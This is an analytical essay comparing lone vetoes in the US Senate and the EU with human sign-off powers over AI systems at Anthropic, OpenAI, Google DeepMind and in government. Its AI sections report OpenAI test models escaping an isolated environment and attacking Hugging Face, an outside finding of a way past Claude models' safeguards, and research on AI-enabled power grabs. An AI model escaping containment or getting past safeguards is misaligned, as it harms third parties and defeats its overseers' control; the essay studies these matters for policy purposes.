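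Any Republican senator can have a nominee taken out of a group, according to Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump’s Diplomatic Nominees* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. This custom matters more than the vote count. The 2025 precedent ended Democrats' power to delay these nominees, but Republicans kept a version of it for themselves. Republican senators have a reason to respect a colleague's objection if they may want to make one later.

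Two retiring Republicans, Thom Tillis and Mitch McConnell, used this custom in the next group of nominees. Tillis objected to Kari Lake as ambassador to Jamaica and Doug Mastriano as ambassador to Slovakia because of their responses to the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Both he and McConnell objected to Nate Morris, the nominee for Colombia, according to Raw Story's *Knives out as Senate GOP turns on itself* (2026). Morris had run an advertisement showing a cutout of McConnell in the back of a garbage truck. The group went forward without these three nominees.

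Both men wanted to keep those people from becoming ambassadors and were not seeking anything in exchange. Because they were leaving the Senate, their colleagues' anger could do them little harm. Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who had tried to help Morris, complained, "All you accomplished was hurting the United States."

Cramer, however, was running out of time. Democrats had won the Senate and were unlikely to advance Trump's nominees after taking over in January, so any nominee still waiting would probably be lost. That frightened the White House, but it also threatened Cramer, because delaying nominees would give him no leverage once Democrats were refusing to confirm them anyway. On 26 November, *Burgum promises help for farmers injured by wetlands regulations* (Simon August, 2026) reported a new promise from the interior secretary. A week later the Senate voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on the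 resolution for a sixth group of nominees. Cramer voted yes, according to the roll call in Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026).

His blanket hold had evidently ended by then, at least for the people in that group, but the rule he wanted thrown out was apparently still in force. He had obtained meetings, a visit and a larger pilot project, which is more than Tuberville got, and the administration could describe them all as listening to farmers.

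### Hungary's vetoes after February 2024

Hungary's longest block was on payments from the European Peace Facility, which refunds governments part of what they spend on arms for Ukraine. Each payment needs unanimous approval. Hungary began blocking them in May 2023, and the backlog grew to about €6.6 billion. At first Hungary complained that Ukraine had put OTP, Hungary's largest bank, on a list of "international sponsors of war". Ukraine suspended the listing in autumn 2023, but Hungary kept blocking the payments.

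A blocker mainly worried about the bank would have agreed at that point. The other governments instead used profits from frozen Russian assets to get Ukraine its weapons, a decision on which Hungary abstained. Governments that had already sent weapons were still waiting for their refunds.

Sanctions renewals gave Hungary better opportunities. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia expire unless all 27 governments renew them every six months. In January 2025 Orbán threatened to let them expire because Ukraine had just stopped Russian gas from crossing its territory. Hungary agreed to the renewal four days before the deadline in return for a Commission statement on energy security, but the gas did not start flowing again.

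Two months later the EU had to renew its travel bans and asset freezes on more than 2,400 people and organisations. Hungary asked for several names to come off the list, and the Council removed four living people, including Russia's sports minister. This is one of the few clear cases of a government winning a real concession with a veto. The other governments gave up about one name in 600, and they could do so by editing the document they were trying to renew, without opening another negotiation.

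Slovakia tried the same method that summer. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, delayed a new package of sanctions for several weeks because he disliked a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas. He gave way after the Commission sent him a letter of assurances, and the EU later adopted the gas plan by qualified majority, over the objections of Slovakia and Hungary.

In early 2026, Hungary vetoed the €90 billion loan to get Russian oil flowing again through a pipeline that crosses Ukraine. This was a much bigger threat, but it only delayed the loan, and Orbán lost power anyway.

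Péter Magyar's new government had much better relations with the EU, but by September 2026 it was also slowing Ukraine's accession. It made its support conditional on laws to protect minorities, including the ethnic Hungarians of western Ukraine. Foreign Minister Anita Orbán, who is not related to the former prime minister, said Ukraine was already working on the changes, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026).

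The veto is good evidence that at least one of Hungary's objections was about more than money, since it outlasted the government that had been trading its consent for money. Only Kyiv could meet this demand, and the treatment of minorities is an ordinary subject in membership talks, though a suspicious observer could still see an attempt to free the Hungarian funds that remained frozen that month.

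### Twelve cases compared

| Case | Demand | Did it concern the matter blocked? | Way round | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craig, 2003 | Four cargo planes | No | Cloture, up to 30 hours of debate each | Part of 2003 | No planes |
| Shelby, 2010 | Contract terms; FBI laboratory | Only for a few posts | Recess appointments | Days, once public | Contract lost; laboratory years later |
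| Duckworth, 2020 | Written assurance about one officer | Yes | Cloture, two hours of debate each | Weeks | Confirmation that he was on the list |
| Cruz, 2021 | Sanctions on a pipeline company | Partly | Cloture, two hours of debate each | Months | A vote, which he lost |
| Tuberville, 2023 | End of the abortion travel policy | No | Cloture; a threatened rule change | About ten months | No concession |
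| Cramer, 2026 | Repeal of a wetlands rule | Only for Interior posts | Group votes | About three and a half months | Meetings and a larger pilot project |
| Hungary, 2023–24: €50 billion in aid | Its frozen EU funds | No | Aid from the other 26 | Seven weeks | €10.2 billion the day before the summit (cause disputed), then only wording |
| Hungary, from 2023: arms refunds | A bank's removal from a list, at first | Partly | Profits from Russian assets | Years | Listing suspended; block continued |
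| Hungary, January 2025: sanctions | Action on Russian gas | Partly | Weaker national measures | Weeks | A statement |
| Hungary, March 2025: sanctions | Removal of several names | Yes | Weaker national measures | Weeks | Four names removed |
| Hungary, early 2026: €90 billion loan | Oil through a pipeline | No | Lending by willing states | Months at most | Delay; the EU raised the money |
| Hungary, September 2026: accession | Minority-rights laws in Ukraine | Yes | None | Unresolved in September | Ukraine was preparing changes |

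### What the counts leave out

These cases are a bad sample because they were all famous enough for somebody to write about. Suppose senators place 100 holds to get something. In 70 cases an official quietly offers a briefing or a document, and the senator withdraws the hold. The other 30 become public quarrels, and the senator wins five of them. Newspaper readers would conclude that blocking works one time in six, when it actually worked 75 times in 100. The sample can also make blocking look more successful than it is, because a senator who asks for something, gets nothing and gives up may go unreported too.

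Some of this quiet blocking shows up in withdrawn nominations. By November 2025 the White House had withdrawn more than 50 nominees, the most in any year for decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominees Withdraw at Record Rate as Rare GOP Dissent Grows* (2025). A growing number had backed out because enough Republican senators said they would not support them, so their defeats do not appear in any roll-call vote. Threats are often private too. In October 2026 senators of both parties warned White House officials that they would hold up nominees in a dispute over satellite support for Ukraine, according to Raw Story's *Rebel Republicans make secret threat to block Trump's nominees over Ukraine* (2026). If the administration had given way at once, few outsiders would have heard of the threat.

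Political scientists have tried to find the missing holds in party leaders' own records. Lawrence Evans and Daniel Lipinski, for example, used the papers of Howard Baker, who led the Senate's Republicans from 1977 to 1985. Such records are a fairer sample than news reports because leaders kept track of routine objections as well as dramatic ones. They are better evidence of who objected to what than of why a senator later withdrew, which is harder to establish.

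EU vetoes are easier to count, since a government must refuse openly in front of 26 others. Kleine and Schramm's count suggests that Hungary's 19 vetoes by late 2025 were more than ten times the average. If so, the average member has cast fewer than two, and all 27 together about 50, nearly two-fifths of them Hungary's. Most of what is known about EU vetoes therefore concerns Viktor Orbán's government and may not apply to a Dutch or Maltese one.

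Counting vetoes also gives a veto that lasts an afternoon the same weight as one that lasts two years, and it leaves out concessions made at the drafting stage. The small number of vetoes therefore does not show that the veto power is unimportant.

### Cheap concessions

In these cases blockers usually got something the other side could easily give. Duckworth got a confirmation, and Cruz got a vote he was likely to lose. Hungary got a statement in January 2025 and four names in March. The demands for the planes, the contract and an end to the travel policy all failed. Granting them would have hurt the other side much more, either directly or by encouraging the next senator to try the same thing.

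The price formulas only partly predict this, since the delay Craig could cause should have won him a large concession. The formulas treat each dispute as the only one, but the Air Force also had to deal with 99 other senators. The view that blockers will trade their vetoes for concessions is right about how often they ask for something unrelated, but it overestimates what they get, at least in public disputes.

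The €10.2 billion is the obvious exception because of its size. But the Commission could present the release as a legal response to a judicial reform, much as the Interior Department could present its pilot project as listening to farmers. Neither had to mention the block. Austin could not have done the same if he had suspended the travel policy, because everyone would have known he did it to end Tuberville's hold.

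Demands related to the blocked matter did better than unrelated ones, which favours the defenders of the veto. But the successful demands were also small, so it is hard to tell whether their relevance or their size helped. A large, related demand would be a better test. Tillis's successful stand over the Federal Reserve comes close, though the investigation he objected to was already failing in court. Hungary's demand for new minority-rights laws in Ukraine may turn out to be another test.

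Majorities seldom had to finish a workaround. Shelby retreated before Obama threatened recess appointments, Tuberville before a vote on the temporary rule, and Orbán accepted the €50 billion before the other 26 governments had to pay it themselves. A workaround can limit what a blocker gets even if nobody uses it, as long as the blocker believes the others would. Cramer had less reason to believe this because Republican leaders were protecting the same privilege for all their members. He held out for more than three months against a majority that did not need his vote.

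## Who can refuse approval for an AI system

AI developers and regulators have also given particular people the power to refuse approval. A *sign-off* is a human approval that an AI system needs before it may be trained, released or allowed to act, and the *approver* is the person or body that gives it. Like Tuberville and Orbán, an approver can block a decision by refusing consent. How much leverage this gives the approver depends on the default, whether anybody can override the refusal, and whether the approver wants anything from the applicant besides a safe system. In late 2026, the companies that build the most powerful models write most of the rules for releasing them.

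### Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two people make the main decision. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff assess the catastrophic risks of its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or release plans may go ahead. The policy sets no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

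The company also needs both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report if a major reason for its decision to proceed is the argument that the risk from AI is high across the industry but its own models add little because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The trust's members hold no stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find this argument tempting. But the officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and so can probably decide whether the board and the trust get a vote, though both receive the report either way.

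The default has become weaker. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

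- Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All the competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

Otherwise, the company would "strongly consider" pausing. No rule commits it to wait in those cases, so an approver who refuses has to rely on personal authority.

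The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, which cannot veto changes. The officer is an employee, so the company could presumably appoint a more agreeable one. In some cases outside experts must also review a Risk Report. They can publish their criticism but cannot block anything.

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would make later models more capable (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced these steps. They are evidence that management will sometimes accept a delay, but they do not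 show whether the officer or the trust would stop a release that management wanted.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. The committee's present power comes from a bargain over OpenAI's 2025 plan to turn its nonprofit-controlled business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has investors but also a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before permitting the change, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who thought the restructuring was a loss for the public.

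One concession requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Another lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require the company to reduce risks, including by halting the release of a model. The attorneys general were reviewing whether a charity would keep control of its purpose, and these demands concerned that question. Hungary also won a concession when it had names removed from a sanctions list, but the attorneys general's demands make a better case for blocking power.

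The ordinary process starts with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*. Top management can approve or reject them. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also do so during development. The board committee oversees these decisions. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI gave the committee authority "along with the full board" to delay a release, which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. The 2025 agreements gave the committee its own approval right, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

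The committee has formally requested a delay twice, according to its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee's requests for more information had also held up models on many other occasions, and he recalled no pushback. These delays resemble the holds that senators use to get a briefing, and the testimony contains no evidence that the committee wanted anything except information and time. OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, or for how long.

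The committee's members have more reason to approve a release than to ask for something in return. All of them except Kolter also sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. In the price formulas, this makes *k*, what the blocker loses by holding out, very high. The nonprofit also depends on the company for staff and resources. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company, and asked OpenAI to say what support the committee gets.

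Blocking a release can also come too late to prevent harm. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. The attack happened during an internal test, so refusing to release the models would not have prevented it. The committee might have been able to intervene, because its remit covers development as well as release, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs.

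In September OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to which it had given that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety framework, last revised in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for this level. The company was rewriting it by mid-August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and has since released Astra. A committee is in a weak position to judge whether safeguards are sufficient while the applicant is still writing the standard.

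OpenAI's promise to stop further development at the Critical level also has less legal force than it seems. In May 2026 the company published a narrower framework to comply with Californian and EU law, and it can face penalties in California for breaking that framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the narrower framework omits the promise.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind requires approval before a release, but the public knows little about who gives it. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets levels at which a model's capabilities could cause severe harm. When a model reaches such a level for misuse, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. "The appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, a third-party summary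 of the framework, that body must approve the case before general release, so the model stays unreleased if the body does nothing.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2025). This change matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's experience showed.

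Google DeepMind's governance body belongs to the company whose releases it approves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment. There is no public record of the body refusing a release or asking for anything in return for approving one.

### Two people to confirm a face

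The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires human sign-off on some individual decisions. Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

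EU or national law can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields in which officials have most use for such systems, if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. The rule does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed it to December 2027.

The two checkers would have very little leverage. They will usually work for the organisation that runs the cameras, and the article does not forbid their employer from asking a third person if one of them refuses. If a guard declined to confirm matches until he got better shifts, his employer could pass the next match to a colleague and lose only a few minutes. An honest doubt about a blurred photograph would still make somebody else look at it. No case of a checker bargaining over a match has come to light, but the rule is not yet in force, so there has been little opportunity for one.

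### A share of the revenue for an export licence

The closest AI-related case of an approver asking for payment concerns chips. US companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China, officially for national security reasons. In April 2025 the government extended this requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

In July the Trump administration indicated that it would grant licences for the H20 as part of a trade truce with China. On 10 August it emerged that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure the licences, according to a source quoted in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). The next day Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's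 chief executive, had bargained him down.

The order of events suggests that the government was charging for approval of a sale it did not mind. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an add-on and an "opportunity to raise government revenue". If officials had already decided that the H20 was safe to sell, they had no security reason to withhold the licence, and if they still thought it dangerous, taking 15 percent of the price would not make it safer. The payment was unrelated to the stated objection, just as Hungary's frozen funds were unrelated to Ukraine.

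The 15 percent payment had a doubtful legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for considering a licence application. As AIwire (2025) noted, export controls do not typically tie market access to a continuing payment, and the legal debate was about whether the 15 percent was a tax. A company that cannot sell without a licence isn't in a good position to decline such an agreement, even though the government could call it voluntary. Nvidia and AMD had the most obvious grounds to sue, but little reason to do so, because they might have lost the licences if they won.

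Critics also worried about future negotiations, and one analyst told Fortune that the export control system might already be damaged. Once a government has accepted money to relax one security control, China can reasonably treat others as negotiable, and allies have less reason to enforce their own controls at their companies' expense.

The first agreement seems to have raised little money. In late August Nvidia told investors that it had received some licences but had not shipped any H20s under them, and that the US government had published no rule requiring the payment. The Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, so a sale needed China's consent as well as that of the US, and paying the US government did not help to obtain it.

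Trump tried again in December 2025, this time allowing sales of the more powerful H200 to China for 25 percent of the revenue, as Çıtak reported in *Trump greenlights H200 AI chip sales to China with 25% revenue cut* (2026). In January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case if they met certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

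By late February Nvidia had a licence to export a small number of H200s to China, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25 percent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). This arrangement was easier to justify legally because the chips are made in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for inspection lets the government tax them as imports, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia still left sales to Chinese data centres out of its forecast for the quarter because it was unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in.

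The increase from 15 to 25 percent may mean that the blocker learned to ask for more, or it may reflect that the H200 is a better chip, since the price formulas predict a higher price when permission is worth more to the applicant. The case shows that an approver can openly ask for money and that two of the world's largest chip companies will agree to pay it. The approver was a president who also controlled tariffs and trade talks, so he had much more to bargain with than a safety officer has.

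### No known case over a model release

Nobody has publicly reported an approver blocking a company's release of an AI model to get an unrelated concession. The table compares the approvers' positions.

| What needs approval | Approver | If approval does not come | Who can override | What else the approver has at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's development and release plans | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | A promised delay in two situations, otherwise a judgment call | The board can change the policy | The officer's job |
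| Release of an OpenAI model | Management, with a board committee able to halt it | No release | Not public | The nonprofit's stake; most members' seats on the company's board |
| General release of a Google DeepMind model at a critical level | An internal governance body | No release | Not public | It is part of the company |
| Acting on a biometric match in the EU | Two trained people | No action | Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities | Usually their jobs |
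| Export of advanced AI chips to China | US Commerce Department | No sale | The president | A share of the revenue |

The first four approvers belong to the applicant or depend on it in some way. If they abuse their power, they risk their jobs or the value of the company they help run, and the applicant could ignore most of their demands. The Commerce Department does not depend on Nvidia, and its approval is the only one for which someone asked for payment.

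The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that people who can refuse approval for an AI system don't trade it for concessions. The public learned of the OpenAI committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify in court. If a safety officer agreed to a release in exchange for more computing power for safety research, outsiders would probably never hear of it, just as they seldom hear of a Senate hold that is settled by a phone call. Some people would also consider such a trade a good one.

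### A government power to block training

The US government reviews some advanced models before their release, but its approval isn't required, since companies can decline a review and release their models anyway. Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to complete a framework for these reviews by 1 August, according to Semafor. The White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials are asking for anything beyond safety tests.

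On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would go much further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and give independent evaluators access to companies similar to what employees have. The government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In a passage quoted by Stanton, Amodei wanted "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions.

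The power over internal use would cover the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also proposed a wait before a much more capable model could help build its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei still opposed a general pause in AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

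Amodei called this an early outline, and Congress would still have to choose the approver and decide what happens if it misses a deadline. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits the day he published it.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, AIAIAI.FYI reported. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, often through rules that only established companies can afford. The charge has some merit, because a company of Anthropic's size can accommodate resident evaluators and months of testing far more easily than a start-up. It is reasonable to ask what the largest companies in an industry would gain when they ask for regulation together.

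But the government could use the same power against Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei says he wants a law because a single careless company could put the public at risk even if all the others were careful. That argument holds whether or not the law would help his business. Sacks's objection would be stronger against a law that covered small developers or let the leading companies choose the evaluators.

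Capture also differs from the problem in the chip case, because a captured approver does favours for the applicant, whereas the US government wanted a share of Nvidia's revenue. A power to block training could lead to either problem. The government may not get that power soon, since Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed.

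The federal government could acquire a financial interest in AI companies before it can block their models. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Not For Private Gain. Nobody has reported that OpenAI offered the shares in return for approval of a model. If the government later gained the power to block models, it would own part of the companies that needed its permission, and its shares would probably be worth more if it approved their models.

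## Should one approver be able to stop an AI system?

AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If this continues, people in such companies may have little left to do except approve or refuse what AI systems propose. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes software for managing these approvals. AI agents carry out low-risk, reversible tasks by themselves, but a person must approve actions such as permanently blocking a bank account or sending sensitive information outside the organisation. If the person refuses, the agent stops. If nobody answers in time, the software cancels the action or keeps it on hold, depending on the organisation's settings.

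Each approver in such an organisation can block a lot of work. People who think lone vetoes are used to extract concessions would expect an approver to demand something eventually, while people who think vetoes protect the public would see the approver as perhaps the last person able to prevent a disaster. The company will also look for a way round an approver who keeps refusing. This is useful when the approver is only bargaining, but it is dangerous when the objection is correct.

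### Refusing and giving orders

An approver who can only refuse can block a model's release but cannot make the model do anything, while someone who can give orders to AI systems can use them for things nobody else has agreed to. Recent writing on AI and the concentration of power is mostly about the power to give orders.

*AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, even in established democracies. Dictators still depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Amodei similarly argues that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

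Suppose a minister illegally orders a benefits office to stop paying people in a town that voted against him. If 200 clerks process the payments, a few dozen refusals would cause trouble, and a newspaper would probably hear about it. If AI systems process the payments and one official approves the changes, she alone decides whether the order takes effect, and the minister can promote, frighten or replace her.

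80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI systems could displace workers and leave most people with far less economic and political power. Hadshar's summary of that work, *New 80k problem profile*, adds that automation could let small groups command large AI workforces and might give one developer a huge lead. As one remedy, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests requiring several independent authorisations before a military AI system takes extreme action. Any one approver could then stop the action by withholding approval. Amodei suggests that a legal review panel or the courts could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons.

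Anyone who fears concentrated power therefore has a reason to want more people who can refuse, provided they cannot also give orders. Linkage weakens this separation, because an approver who offers to sign in exchange for control of a company's computers, or a say in how it trains its next model, is using a refusal to gain the power to give orders. Such a concession could do more damage than a payment of money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread control of AI is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. The safety of a power to refuse also depends largely on whether its holder is accountable and whether others can contest the refusal.

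### What one alert person can see

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for a formal veto over military and abusive uses of AI research. They think current ethics reviews spread responsibility so widely that nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop anything. In their toy model, each of *n* people carries 1/*n* of the responsibility, and each extra person multiplies the chance of effective coordination by 0.95. With six people, only about 13 percent of the responsibility is enforceable. They assume the figure is 100 percent if somebody has a binding veto, so the model cannot show that a veto would work.

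Their historical evidence is better. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin became available. Since that scandal, review boards have had to approve federally funded research on people before it starts. But these boards are committees, and Sahoo and colleagues call a veto held by one person dangerous because that person may act from bias, politics or self-interest. Their model charter for a university sets up an eight-member committee in which any member can start a review, but five must vote to block.

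A committee can miss a danger that one member notices. Suppose each approver independently spots a real danger half the time and wrongly sees danger in 10% of safe releases.

| Who must object to stop a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single approver | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 88% | 27% |
| Two of three | 50% | 3% |
| Five of eight | 36% | Under 0.1% |

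Letting any one of three people stop a release catches far more dangers than a majority vote among them, but it also blocks about a quarter of the safe releases. The table understates how well committees would do, since it assumes that members vote without talking, and an alert member might persuade the others. It also overstates how well the group of three would do, because people who work in the same office and read the same test results tend to miss the same things.

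Letting one approver stop an AI system is easiest to justify when delay does little harm. A chatbot's release can usually wait a month. Even an hour's delay may be too long when restarting a safety-critical industrial process, another action for which the software described earlier could require approval. Blocking a model can also leave people less safe if they were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. An organisation therefore has to choose the default separately for each kind of action, preferably before a decision is urgent.

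### What an approver could charge

Suppose a release is worth 60 to a firm, and refusing costs the approver 6 in strained relations with colleagues. Under the price formulas, an approver with no real objection can charge (60 − 6) / 2 = 27 if nobody can override her. If the firm can appeal at a cost of 10, she can charge only (10 − 6) / 2 = 2.

An approver who expects the release to do harm of 80 would need at least 80 − 6 = 74 to consent. The firm will pay at most 60, so the release stays blocked. But if an appeal costs 10 and is sure to succeed, the firm will appeal and release the system anyway. It ends up 60 − 10 = 50 better off, and if the approver was right, other people suffer harm of 80.

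| The approver | If nobody can override her | If an appeal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no real objection | Charges 27 | Charges 2 |
| Sees harm of 80 | No release | The release goes ahead |

A cheap appeal defeats the honest refusal as easily as the demand for payment.

Even a sincere approver could be open to offers. If she expected harm of 40 instead of 80, the price without an appeal would be (60 + 40 − 6) / 2 = 47, and both she and the firm would gain from the deal, but the public would still suffer the harm. Defenders of the veto see such payments as compensation, which makes sense when a government accepts money for a burden on its own citizens. Here the approver would be paid for a burden on strangers, so nobody should be able to buy her consent.

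Threats can work as well as money. If an approver who sees harm of 80 would lose a job worth 70 to her by refusing, she would accept as little as 10, and an even split of the gains would give her 35. Protecting her from dismissal restores the block. It also slightly helps an approver who is only bargaining. If she loses nothing by refusing, her price rises from 27 to 30 without an appeal, and from 2 to 5 with one.

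An approver can demand more when more work depends on her signature. If one approval covers AI work worth 6,000, an approver whom nobody can override could charge 2,997. Few companies would leave anyone in that position for long. Replacing her with someone more agreeable would solve their problem whether she was holding out for a payment or had a valid objection.

### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

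In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop an AI model even though its reviews of new models were voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked everyone's access to make sure it complied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the department's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

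A warning from one company, Amazon, had set this off. Its security researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards, and its chief executive told the Treasury secretary, according to War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication. The think tank CEPA pointed out that US and British officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Reviews can miss problems that an outsider finds later, which is a good reason to have some way of stopping a model quickly.

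The government handled the warning badly. Its letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to *Who pulls the plug?* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic inferred what it thought was the problem and concluded that other widely available models could do the same. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected that nobody could have known the rule in advance and that other companies with similar models had received no such letter. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, which partly answers the complaint about unequal treatment.

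The approver was also in another dispute with the applicant. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The two sides were still in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A block on the company's best models would have given an official who wanted those contract terms changed strong leverage.

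There is no report that anyone used it that way. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks whom Fortune (2026) cited. They lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. These commitments all concern security, so they were more relevant to the dispute than Hungary's frozen funds were when it linked them to aid for Ukraine. But the promise about future models went well beyond a fault in Fable 5, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the restrictions.

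Outsiders cannot check whether the government and Anthropic discussed anything else. The government presented its evidence verbally and settled the matter in private letters, without publishing a standard, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). A White House adviser reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault, while Anthropic said nobody had shown it a method that produced a harmful result. The European Parliament had the same difficulty checking what was discussed over Hungary's €10.2 billion.

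### Reasons in writing

If the approver had to give her reasons for a refusal in writing, and could cite only dangers, the firm would know what to fix and others could check whether it had. Lutnick's letter would have failed this test. Amodei would let the government block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could make these risks worse. Almost any official outside the firm could check that a refusal names one of these four, but only someone who can question the approver and read her messages could find out whether it is her real reason.

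The obvious way to cheat is to invent a danger. An approver who could charge 27 has a good motive to write a convincing but false warning about cyberattacks.

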